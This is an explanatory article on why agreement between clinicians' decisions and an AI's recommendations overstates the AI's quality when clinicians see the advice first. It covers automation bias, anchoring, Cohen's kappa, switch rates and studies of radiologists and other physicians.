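# Why agreement with human decisions is a contaminated measure of an AI when people see its advice

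## What does it mean to score an AI by human agreement?

Developers, hospitals and regulators often judge an AI adviser by how often people's decisions match its recommendations. Suppose a doctor opens a chest scan that the software has already marked "normal". She sees nothing worrying in the images and clicks "approve", and the system logs a match. At the end of the quarter, the hospital finds that its doctors agreed with the software on 96% of scans and takes that as evidence that the software reads scans well.

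Whether the doctor's agreement with the software is evidence that the software was right depends on how she reached her answer, which the log doesn't record. She might have called the scan normal on her own, or she might have noticed a faint shadow and dismissed it because the software had found nothing. In the second case, her answer is a copy of the software's, so comparing the two doesn't test the software.

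### The scores and what rests on them

The agreement rate, which medical papers often call concordance, is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the AI's recommendation. Most of the confusion in this area comes from mixing up two versions of it. Unaided agreement is the rate when people decide without seeing the AI's advice, as when a radiologist writes her report and a colleague later compares it with the software's finding. Assisted agreement is the rate when people see the advice before their final decision, as the doctor with the chest scan did.

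Some researchers deliberately collect human decisions made without the AI's advice. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and language models label texts, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement. Clinicians interviewed for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* suggested recording the clinician's first opinion, showing the AI's prediction, and then recording whether the clinician changed the decision. This would provide both an unaided and an aided decision for the same case.

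Software in daily use tends to produce other scores. An acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that users approve, and an override rate is the share they reject. Override rates are a familiar measure for pop-up warnings about drug interactions. An edit rate is the share of AI drafts that someone changes before signing, or sometimes the amount of text changed. Edit rates are easy to obtain in radiology because, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, human oversight there most often means that radiologists review and edit the AI's output before it enters the patient's record.

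People have to see a recommendation to accept, override or edit it. Acceptance, override and edit rates are therefore always assisted scores, but a hospital can choose to measure agreement unaided, using decisions made without seeing the AI's advice. These three rates also miss whatever the AI failed to raise. If a drug checker doesn't flag a dangerous pair of drugs, there is no warning to override, so the override rate doesn't count the failure.

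Regulators use agreement rates when approving diagnostic tests, and hospitals use them to monitor AI after launch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), tells test makers to report agreement with an existing method when no better benchmark exists or can be constructed. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that shows hospitals how often AI results match the radiology report, alongside national benchmarks and figures from similar facilities. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with past reports was fairly common because it is relatively simple. Such a rate is assisted if the radiologist had the AI's result on screen while writing the report, and unaided if not.

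People can also use agreement to help decide whether an AI may act without prior review. For example, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) names agreement with physicians as a measure of the system's performance in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

### Four things the number might mean

A manager who reads "96% agreement" may conclude that the software is accurate, that it decides as an independent expert would, that doctors find it acceptable, or that it changes what doctors do. These are different claims, and one can easily be true while another is false.

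Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the judgement or test result that scorers treat as the right answer. For a suspicious spot on a mammogram, it might be the biopsy. Under the FDA guidance, a maker may report sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the test flags) and specificity (the share without it whom the test clears) only when the test is compared with a reference standard. If it is compared with anything else, the same calculations are called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

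The guidance illustrates the reason with 220 hypothetical patients. A new test and an established method agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%, but the reference standard shows that both are wrong in seven of those 211.

Disagreement is no better as a guide to the AI's errors. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study of radiologists in Singapore, found that consultants agreed with the AI 84.1% of the time and junior residents 81.4%. The AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings where consultants disagreed with it, and in 560 of the 838 where junior residents did. A score based only on agreement would count all of those correct readings against the AI.

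The FDA guidance advises against sending only the disagreements to an expert and correcting the score accordingly. This procedure assumes that both sides were right wherever they agreed. Cases can then move from "disagree" to "agree" but never the other way, so the score can only rise or stay the same. Even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it. In the 220-patient example, the expert's review raises the score from 95.9% to 99.5% but leaves the seven shared errors uncorrected.

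Similarity to an independent expert is a more modest goal, and often a sensible one. A hospital might want software that sorts referrals the way its senior consultant would. Agreement with decisions the consultant made without seeing the software's advice measures this directly, but a low figure is hard to interpret because the software will agree poorly with the consultant whether it is better or worse.

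Assisted scores are the right tool for measuring acceptability, since the question is how people respond to advice they have seen. If doctors dismiss nine warnings in ten, the hospital has a problem whether or not the warnings are correct. But the cause may lie outside the advice. Health Education England describes alert fatigue, in which staff ignore alerts after too many false ones, and aversion bias, a scepticism about AI that persists despite strong evidence of good performance.

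The remaining reading is influence, or how far the advice changes what people decide. Assisted agreement alone cannot measure this. Suppose two clinics both report 96% assisted agreement. Without the advice, doctors would have matched the software on 95% of cases at the first clinic and 70% at the second, so the advice changed at least a quarter of the decisions at the second.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between hospitals. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, found that patterns of agreement between people and AI differed from site to site. Such differences could arise because the patients differ or because the software works less well on one hospital's scanners. Where staff can see the AI's output, the differences could also arise because staff at some sites defer to it more.

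### What "contaminated" means

Personnel psychologists have long called this problem criterion contamination. The criterion is the outside standard they check a hiring test against, such as later job performance. In an example from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical reasoning test, then rates that employee's decision making. The rating may reflect the known score as much as the employee's ability, or more. The test will seem to predict performance partly because its result influenced the rating. The document includes criterion contamination in a list of biasing factors adapted from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor.

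The AI's recommendation plays the same role here as the test score, and the doctor's decision plays the role of the supervisor's rating. The agreement score is contaminated when the recommendation has influenced the decision it is scored against.

The FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests gives much the same rule. It defines a reference standard as taking no account of the result of the test under evaluation, and it warns that comparing a new test with a procedure that incorporates that test will tend to overestimate agreement. By that definition, a doctor who has already seen the software display "normal" cannot provide the reference standard for that software by approving its result, however senior the doctor is. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces random error but not bias.

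If the software is better than the doctor, deferring to it may be the best thing she can do for the patient, but her decision is no longer an independent check. Seeing the advice can also lower agreement. Health Education England describes a rejection bias, in which clinicians dismiss advice without due consideration because it contradicts their intuition.

Two mechanisms cause most of the increase in agreement when people see an AI's advice. One is anchoring, in which a first value or suggestion influences a later judgement. For example, a radiologist who sees the AI's measurement of 14 mm might measure a nodule as 15 mm, when she would have measured it as 18 mm on her own. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, take the idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and note that the bias is strongest when the suggestion falls in a plausible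 range. This makes a good AI system harder to validate, because even its mistakes will usually look plausible.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. For example, a doctor sees "normal" and does not scroll through the remaining images. This differs from anchoring, in which a radiologist still does the measuring. Health Education England adds that automation bias is more likely when the advice arrives early, since people may stop looking for contrary evidence once they have a superficially reasonable answer.

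Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Experience only partly protects people from it. In one experiment the review summarises, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### Cohen's kappa, and what it leaves uncorrected

Agreement rates have another weakness, which has nothing to do with influence. When most cases have the same answer, two readers will match often without much skill on either side. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

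kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which the AI and the human would match if each assigned labels at their usual frequencies, regardless of the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose the AI and a clinician each call 90% of scans normal. By chance alone, both would say "normal" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scans and "abnormal" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total chance agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 90% of scans, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This means their agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect, even though 90% sounds excellent.

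Kappa has known limits even in the uses it was designed for. The FDA guidance discourages reporting kappa or any other measure of overall agreement by itself, because a high score can hide poor performance on the cases that matter. In one of its examples, overall agreement is 96.5%, yet the new test flags only 40 of the 59 patients who test positive by the comparison method.

These measures also change with prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. In the guidance's example of 220 patients, both tests stay just as good when the number of patients without the condition is quadrupled. Yet overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, while kappa, calculated from the same counts, falls from 0.87 to 0.81.

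The more serious limit is that kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the AI's influence on the clinician. Suppose the clinician in our example first read 100 scans unaided. She and the AI both called 85 normal and 5 abnormal, and they disagreed on the other 10, five in each direction. If she instead sees the AI's answers first and adopts them on eight of those ten scans, four in each direction, agreement rises to 98%. She still calls 90 scans normal, so chance agreement is still 82%. Kappa doubles from about 0.44 to 0.16 / 0.18, or about 0.89, even though the AI has not changed.

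Kappa cannot distinguish a person deferring to the AI from two independent readers finding the same abnormality. Its chance term depends only on how often each party uses each label, and any agreement above that level counts as genuine, including agreement produced by deference.

Agreement among the humans has the same flaw. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing several annotators the same AI suggestions also raises their agreement with one another. Researchers often take high agreement as a sign that a panel's labels are reliable, but if every panellist has read the same AI draft, a high kappa may reflect little more than the draft.

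## How far does seeing advice change a person's judgement?

The more often visible advice changes people's answers, the more it contaminates an agreement score. Psychologists were measuring such changes long before hospitals bought AI software, in experiments on anchoring and advice-taking.

### Anchors and advisers

Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an exact estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Participants had seen the wheel spin, so they had no reason to think the number was informative. Paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

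An AI's recommendation usually does carry information, so moving towards it can be sensible. Judge-adviser experiments suit that situation better. A participant, the "judge", writes down a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. Researchers summarise the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

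Suppose a radiologist measures a nodule at 18 mm, sees the AI's measurement of 14 mm, and settles on 15 mm. Her weight of advice, the fraction of the way she moved toward the AI's figure, is (15 − 18) / (14 − 18) = 0.75. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

The formula works only for numbers, but many recommendations are verdicts such as "cancer" or "no cancer". For verdicts, the natural counterpart is the switch rate. It measures how often seeing the advice makes a person adopt it, among cases where they would have disagreed with the AI unaided.

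Anchoring experiments show people moving towards numbers they ought to ignore, but research on advice has often found the opposite failing. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) notes that people who have the choice often discount other people's advice relative to their own judgement. One possible reason for the difference is that people in the advice studies have already committed to an answer, whereas a doctor may see the software's result before forming one. Neither body of work settles what a doctor will do with an AI's recommendation, so experiments on clinicians are better evidence.

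### Wrong advice compared with right advice

The starkest figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment mentioned earlier. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

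When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms and moderately experienced ones for 81.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 24.8%. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, to 45.5%.

Experience helped, but even the "moderately experienced" radiologists had little of it. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that these 11 radiologists had an average of 13 months' experience with mammograms, compared with five months for the 11 inexperienced ones and almost 11 years for the five very experienced ones.

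The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level, but its percentages don't transfer to a working clinic. The suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and no patient depended on the answers. The researchers also made 30% of the test suggestions wrong, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. It's hard to say whether these conditions made the radiologists more or less likely to be misled. They may check less carefully when no patient is at stake, but they may also become more suspicious than they would be at work if they keep catching errors.

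A more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledged, is that nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, both of which raise the agreement score. If these radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, the help and the harm would each account for about 30 points.

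In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) looked separately at how doctors classify a lesion and how they decide to manage it. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional written cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that was either sound or deliberately wrong. Residents recommended the correct management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84.0% of cases with a sound estimate and 67.3% of cases with a wrong one. They classified the lesion correctly in 72.7% of cases with a sound estimate and 62.0% with a wrong one, a smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

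If the difference is real, a resident may classify a lesion correctly and still rely on the risk figure when deciding whether to biopsy it. A hospital that compared only classifications would then underestimate the software's influence. Nearly all of the effect on management came from the ten residents in their first three years, whose accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Among the ten advanced residents, it fell from 90.7% to 89.3%. The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so a subtler error might have misled more of the advanced residents. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without an estimate.

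Doctors also defer to faulty advice from language models, even after training and when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

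Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The flawed group had error-free advice on three of its six cases, so it probably scored below 73.3% on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the training partly protected participants from flawed advice.

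### Wrong advice compared with none

To measure how far advice changes a decision, we need to know what people decide without it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

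When the three inexperienced readers judged those falsely marked spots without the software, they rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear. With it, they rated only 7 of 30 that way, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced readers went from 18 certainly clear ratings to 14, a change small enough to be due to chance. The three most experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times.

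The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 0.69 to 1.00, so they found every real aneurysm. A hospital could reasonably decide that this was worth some unnecessary MRIs. But each time the software led them to report an aneurysm, their agreement with it would rise just as much whether or not the aneurysm was real.

An AI can also influence people by flagging nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service, who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers fixated less often and for less time on those cases. This looks like automation bias in the form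 of a shortened search. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

In a larger trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. The Hospitalist reports that 457 clinicians in 13 US states took part, with nine written cases each. Without AI advice, they diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time. Seeing predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%.

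Some clinicians also saw explanations of the model's predictions. These did not reduce the harm, according to pslhub's 2023 summary of the trial, although they should have helped clinicians notice the bias. A standard model's predictions and explanations together raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found much the same in mammography. They varied how much explanation radiologists received, from none to a heatmap of suspicious areas plus a list of the case's attributes. Across 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in two experiments, both right and wrong suggestions influenced diagnoses at every level of explanation. The study therefore offers little sign that explanations restore the independence of a doctor's decision.

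### When people give the advice too little weight

Researchers designed several of these experiments to detect people following bad advice, so it's unsurprising that they found some who did. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) used a real AI model without planted errors and found that experts gave its advice too little weight.

In one experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with a model's estimated probabilities and sometimes without. The reference standard was the combined judgement of five specialist radiologists. The model was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

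To see why, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading. Leaving out a constant term, their model is:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds unaided)

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it's absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the condition than if not. The radiologists gave this evidence an estimated weight of 0.26 and their own information 0.87, whereas an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1.

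Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's output is nine times more likely if the condition is present than if it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, she would raise it to only about 35%.

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. If a radiologist and the software both flag a faint shadow, their findings are largely the same evidence, and she shouldn't count it twice. The researchers use this to explain why assistance helped when the AI's predictions were confident but made judgements worse when they were uncertain.

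These radiologists gave the AI's advice less weight than an ideal reasoner would, but it still changed their judgements. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. Any such shift contaminates agreement as a measure of the AI, because an evaluator who relied on the narrower gap would be counting the AI's influence on the radiologists as evidence of its quality.

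*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) also reports considerable resistance to AI advice. In the trial, 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious tissue. They disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases.

That 16% is a share of all 1,034 decisions in the analysis, including the many where the endoscopist was already right. Regrouping the published counts by whether the endoscopist agreed with the AI unaided gives a clearer picture:

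| | Disagreed unaided | Then adopted the AI's verdict | Agreed unaided | Then moved away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 240 | 86 (36%) | 640 | 11 (2%) |
| AI wrong | 70 | 20 (29%) | 84 | 5 (6%) |
| All decisions | 310 | 106 (34%) | 724 | 16 (2%) |

The table treats each verdict as a yes-or-no answer, so an endoscopist and an AI that are both wrong count as agreeing. When the endoscopist was wrong and the AI was right, the endoscopist kept the wrong answer in 154 of 240 cases (64%), which is much stronger resistance than the 16% figure suggests.

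The switch rate across all cases was 106 in 310, or 34%. The reversal rate, the share of unaided agreements with the AI that seeing its advice turns into disagreements, was 16 in 724, or about 2%. Because switches outnumbered reversals, agreement with the AI rose from 70.0% to 78.7%. Some of these changes may have come from watching the video again rather than from the advice.

The switch rate also depended little on whether the AI was right. Endoscopists adopted its verdict in 36% of the disagreements where it was right and 29% of those where it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. If they were good at telling sound advice from unsound, the gap should be much larger.

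### Is it the algorithm that people resist?

Roser and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform well. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularised the term in 2015. In their experiments, people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. Other researchers have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm.

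The endoscopy trial can't show whether its participants were averse to algorithms or just attached to their own opinions, because nobody received the same advice from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues made that comparison by showing 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written advice. They told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, although human experts wrote all of it. Each physician received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two.

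Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI. But the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses, and inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. About 28% of radiologists got both of the cases with inaccurate advice wrong, while another 28% resisted the bad advice both times. Among emergency and internal medicine physicians, 42% got both cases wrong.

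A doctor who says she distrusts AI may follow its advice as readily as her colleagues do. A hospital therefore can't use a survey showing that its staff are sceptical as evidence that they decide independently of the software.

### What might decide the direction

Experience is the most obvious explanation for why advice sways some people more than others. The least experienced readers changed their judgements most in both the aneurysm study and the mammography experiment. But the most experienced group had only three people in the aneurysm study and five in the mammography experiment, and those five still performed badly. Experience may also make people too reluctant to accept good advice. In the endoscopy trial, the four experts were more likely than the others to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported, although this rests on 11 decisions. A later analysis of the chest X-ray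 data, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted the effect of AI assistance.

How much advice sways a doctor also depends on how difficult that doctor finds the case. In the comparison of AI and human labels, physicians did much better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice on two X-rays where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. On another X-ray, most physicians did well whatever the advice. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, assistance improved radiologists' judgements when the radiologists were unsure and worsened them when the radiologists were confident that a condition was absent. An average switch rate can therefore hide a lot of deference on the cases where a hospital would most want an independent opinion.

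There is less evidence on time pressure, because none of these experiments was designed to vary it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that busy users may use explanations selectively to justify a decision they already intend to make. Reading times are indirect evidence. In the aneurysm study, where the researchers told readers to look at the software's markings first, average reading time fell by about a quarter. In Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray study, radiologists took 4% longer with the AI. Perhaps the aneurysm readers used the software to shorten their search while the chest X-ray readers treated it as something extra to consider, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

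Trust may affect how far people follow an AI's advice. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. But changing people's attitudes to AI has had little effect on its influence. When Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists videos about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both, the AI's suggestions still influenced their diagnoses. Trust can also change with experience of a system. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested student and qualified radiographers with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and their stated trust fell during the study.

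People probably underrate the effort it takes to disagree with advice. A doctor can check a highlighted spot on a scan by looking at it, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesises that checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify.

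Disagreeing with the software can also carry social and legal risks. Two of the nine readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up on the software's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that a positive AI finding unsettles referring doctors, and that the radiologist then has to justify a different opinion. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. That may be true when doctors expect to be blamed for copying a mistake, but accountability could make them agree more often if they expect to be blamed for overruling the software.

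A hospital therefore can't take a switch rate from a published study and apply it to its own software. Even within one hospital, the rate may differ between a night shift of first-year residents and a day shift of consultants using the same product. It may also change after an update makes the software easier to check, or after a lawsuit makes overruling it feel riskier. The hospital has to measure the influence itself by comparing its staff's decisions with and without the advice.

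## How much does visible advice inflate the agreement score?

When doctors can see the software's advice on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan is normal, the agreement score depends on unaided agreement (a), the switch rate (s) and the reversal rate (r):

assisted agreement = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)s

If a is 80%, s is 60% and r is 5%, doctors reading 100 scans would agree with the software on 80 of them without seeing its advice. Seeing the advice leads them to disagree on four of those, leaving 76 (the a(1 − r) term). They would have disagreed on the other 20, but they adopt the software's verdict on 12 of them (the (1 − a)s term). The hospital therefore records 88% agreement instead of 80%.

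Subtracting unaided agreement gives the exposure effect:

exposure effect = (1 − a)s − ar

Visible advice inflates the agreement score here by 12 − 4, or 8 percentage points. In the endoscopy trial, switches added about 10 points and reversals removed about 1.5, for a net inflation of about 8.5 points.

The switch rate acts only on cases where people would have disagreed, so the same switch rate inflates a low score more than a high one. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, used a formula of the same shape to describe how people label ambiguous images when they see a proposed label. Leaving out a constant close to one, it is the formula above with no reversals. They estimated the switch rate for four sets of images:

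| Images | Chose the label when nobody proposed it | Chose it when proposed | Estimated switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 78.6% | 10% |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 22% |
| Mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 36% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 58% |

The plankton images had the highest estimated switch rate, but the proposals raised agreement by only 5.7 points, about half the rise for mouse bone. Annotators already chose the proposed plankton label 86% of the time unaided, so there was little disagreement left to remove. The formula matches the general pattern but fits only loosely, predicting about 94% agreement for plankton when the observed figure was 92%.

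### When advice lowers agreement

The exposure effect is negative when people reverse away from the advice often enough that ar exceeds (1 − a)s. A low reversal rate can be enough, because most cases usually start in agreement. If unaided agreement is 90%, switching to the advice in 10% of the disagreements adds one point, while reversing 5% of the agreements removes 4.5 points, so the score falls to 86.5%. A hospital with sceptical staff could therefore underrate its software by showing them the advice.

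Visible advice seems seldom to lower agreement. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to classify objects in photographs, sometimes with a proposed class and sometimes without. The proposal raised the share choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in one collection, but by only 4.5 points for animals in the same collection. In two other collections the share rose by 6 or 7 points. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, it fell by 1.8 points, which the researchers treat as a weak or absent bias. The proposals came from other people's earlier annotations, so these figures measure the effect of suggestions in general, not of AI advice specifically.

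### Good and bad systems start to look alike

Visible advice also narrows the gaps between systems' scores, which makes it harder for a buyer to identify the best one. Under the formula, the gap between two systems' assisted scores is the unaided gap multiplied by (1 − s − r) if people have the same switch rate (s) and reversal rate (r) for both.

The table shows what happens to two systems, one with 90% unaided agreement and one with 60%, when there are no reversals:

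| Switch rate | Score of the 90% system | Score of the 60% system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 30% | 93% | 72% | 21 points |
| 60% | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| 90% | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

At a switch rate of 60%, the 30-point gap shrinks to 12. A hospital would need roughly three times as many cases to detect the smaller gap as reliably. As the switch rate approaches 100%, every system's score does too, even if the system gives random verdicts.

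Compression also undermines pass marks. Suppose a hospital will only buy software that reaches 95% agreement. If doctors who disagree with the software switch to its answer 90% of the time, it passes even if they would have matched it on only half of their cases without seeing its advice.

Visible advice can even reverse the ranking of two systems if one is more persuasive. Suppose doctors would match product A on 90% of cases unaided and adopt its advice in 20% of the rest, so A scores 92%. They would match product B on only 70% of cases unaided, but its advice is hard to check, so they adopt it in 80% of the rest. B scores 94%. A hospital that chose by assisted agreement would buy B, even though its doctors would agree with B less often unaided.

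### One score fits many explanations

A hospital that knew s and r could reverse the calculation and recover unaided agreement. It usually knows only the assisted score, which is one equation with three unknowns. All of these situations produce 96%:

| Unaided agreement | Switch rate | Reversal rate | Assisted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| 60% | 90% | 0% | 96% |
| 100% | does not apply | 4% | 96% |

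If doctors would have agreed with the software 60% of the time without seeing its advice, the advice produced more than a third of the matches. If they would have agreed every time, seeing the advice only made them agree less often.

If seeing the advice never turns people against it, unaided agreement is (assisted agreement − s) / (1 − s), where s is the switch rate. Schmarje and colleagues use this formula to correct their labels. The result still depends heavily on s. For an assisted score of 96%, a switch rate of 60% implies unaided agreement of 90%, a rate of 80% implies 80%, and a rate of 90% implies 60%. Someone who guessed a switch rate of 80% when it was really 90% would overstate unaided agreement by 20 points.

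Schmarje and colleagues used a default switch rate of 10% for every dataset because they don't expect anyone to know the rate precisely in practice. Their full correction, which also draws on how often people confuse particular classes, removed between 20% and 65% of the bias. Penquitt and colleagues applied a correction from earlier work and removed between 9% and 57%. Both teams could measure the remaining bias only because they also had labels from people who hadn't seen a proposal.

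A hospital that hid the advice on some cases could measure the exposure effect, but not s and r separately. An effect of zero could mean that the advice changed nothing, or that switches and reversals cancelled out. To separate them, the hospital would need to record each doctor's decision before and after seeing the advice, as in the endoscopy trial.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy stands still

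Agreement can rise without decisions getting better. Suppose the AI and the doctor are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. On a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so unaided agreement is 68%. They disagree in the other 32% of cases, and each is right in half of those, or 16% of all cases.

Suppose the doctor now sees the AI's advice and adopts it in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. She corrects her own mistake in 9.6% of all cases and abandons a right answer in another 9.6%. Her accuracy and the AI's both remain at 80%, but their agreement rises from 68% to 87.2%.

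Mistakes have also become harder to find. The doctor and the AI are now both wrong in 13.6% of cases, up from 4%, so a hospital that investigates only disagreements will miss more than three times as many shared errors.

A weaker AI makes the result worse. If the doctor is right 85% of the time and the AI 70%, unaided agreement is 64%. If she switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, agreement rises to 85.6% while her accuracy falls from 85% to 76%. She would do better if she switched more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong, but the agreement score can't show whether she does.

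Something similar happened in an experiment with real reviewers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted each figure, but they had prepared the figures themselves. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one.

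That extra step in the form made people reject fewer figures, which means they agreed with the supposed AI more often. They missed more of its errors, but they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy did not clearly change. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of conceptual errors, which required an understanding of the reporting rules to catch. An AI that makes conceptual errors would therefore get a better agreement score from these reviewers than one that makes the same number of spelling errors, even though the conceptual errors may do more damage.

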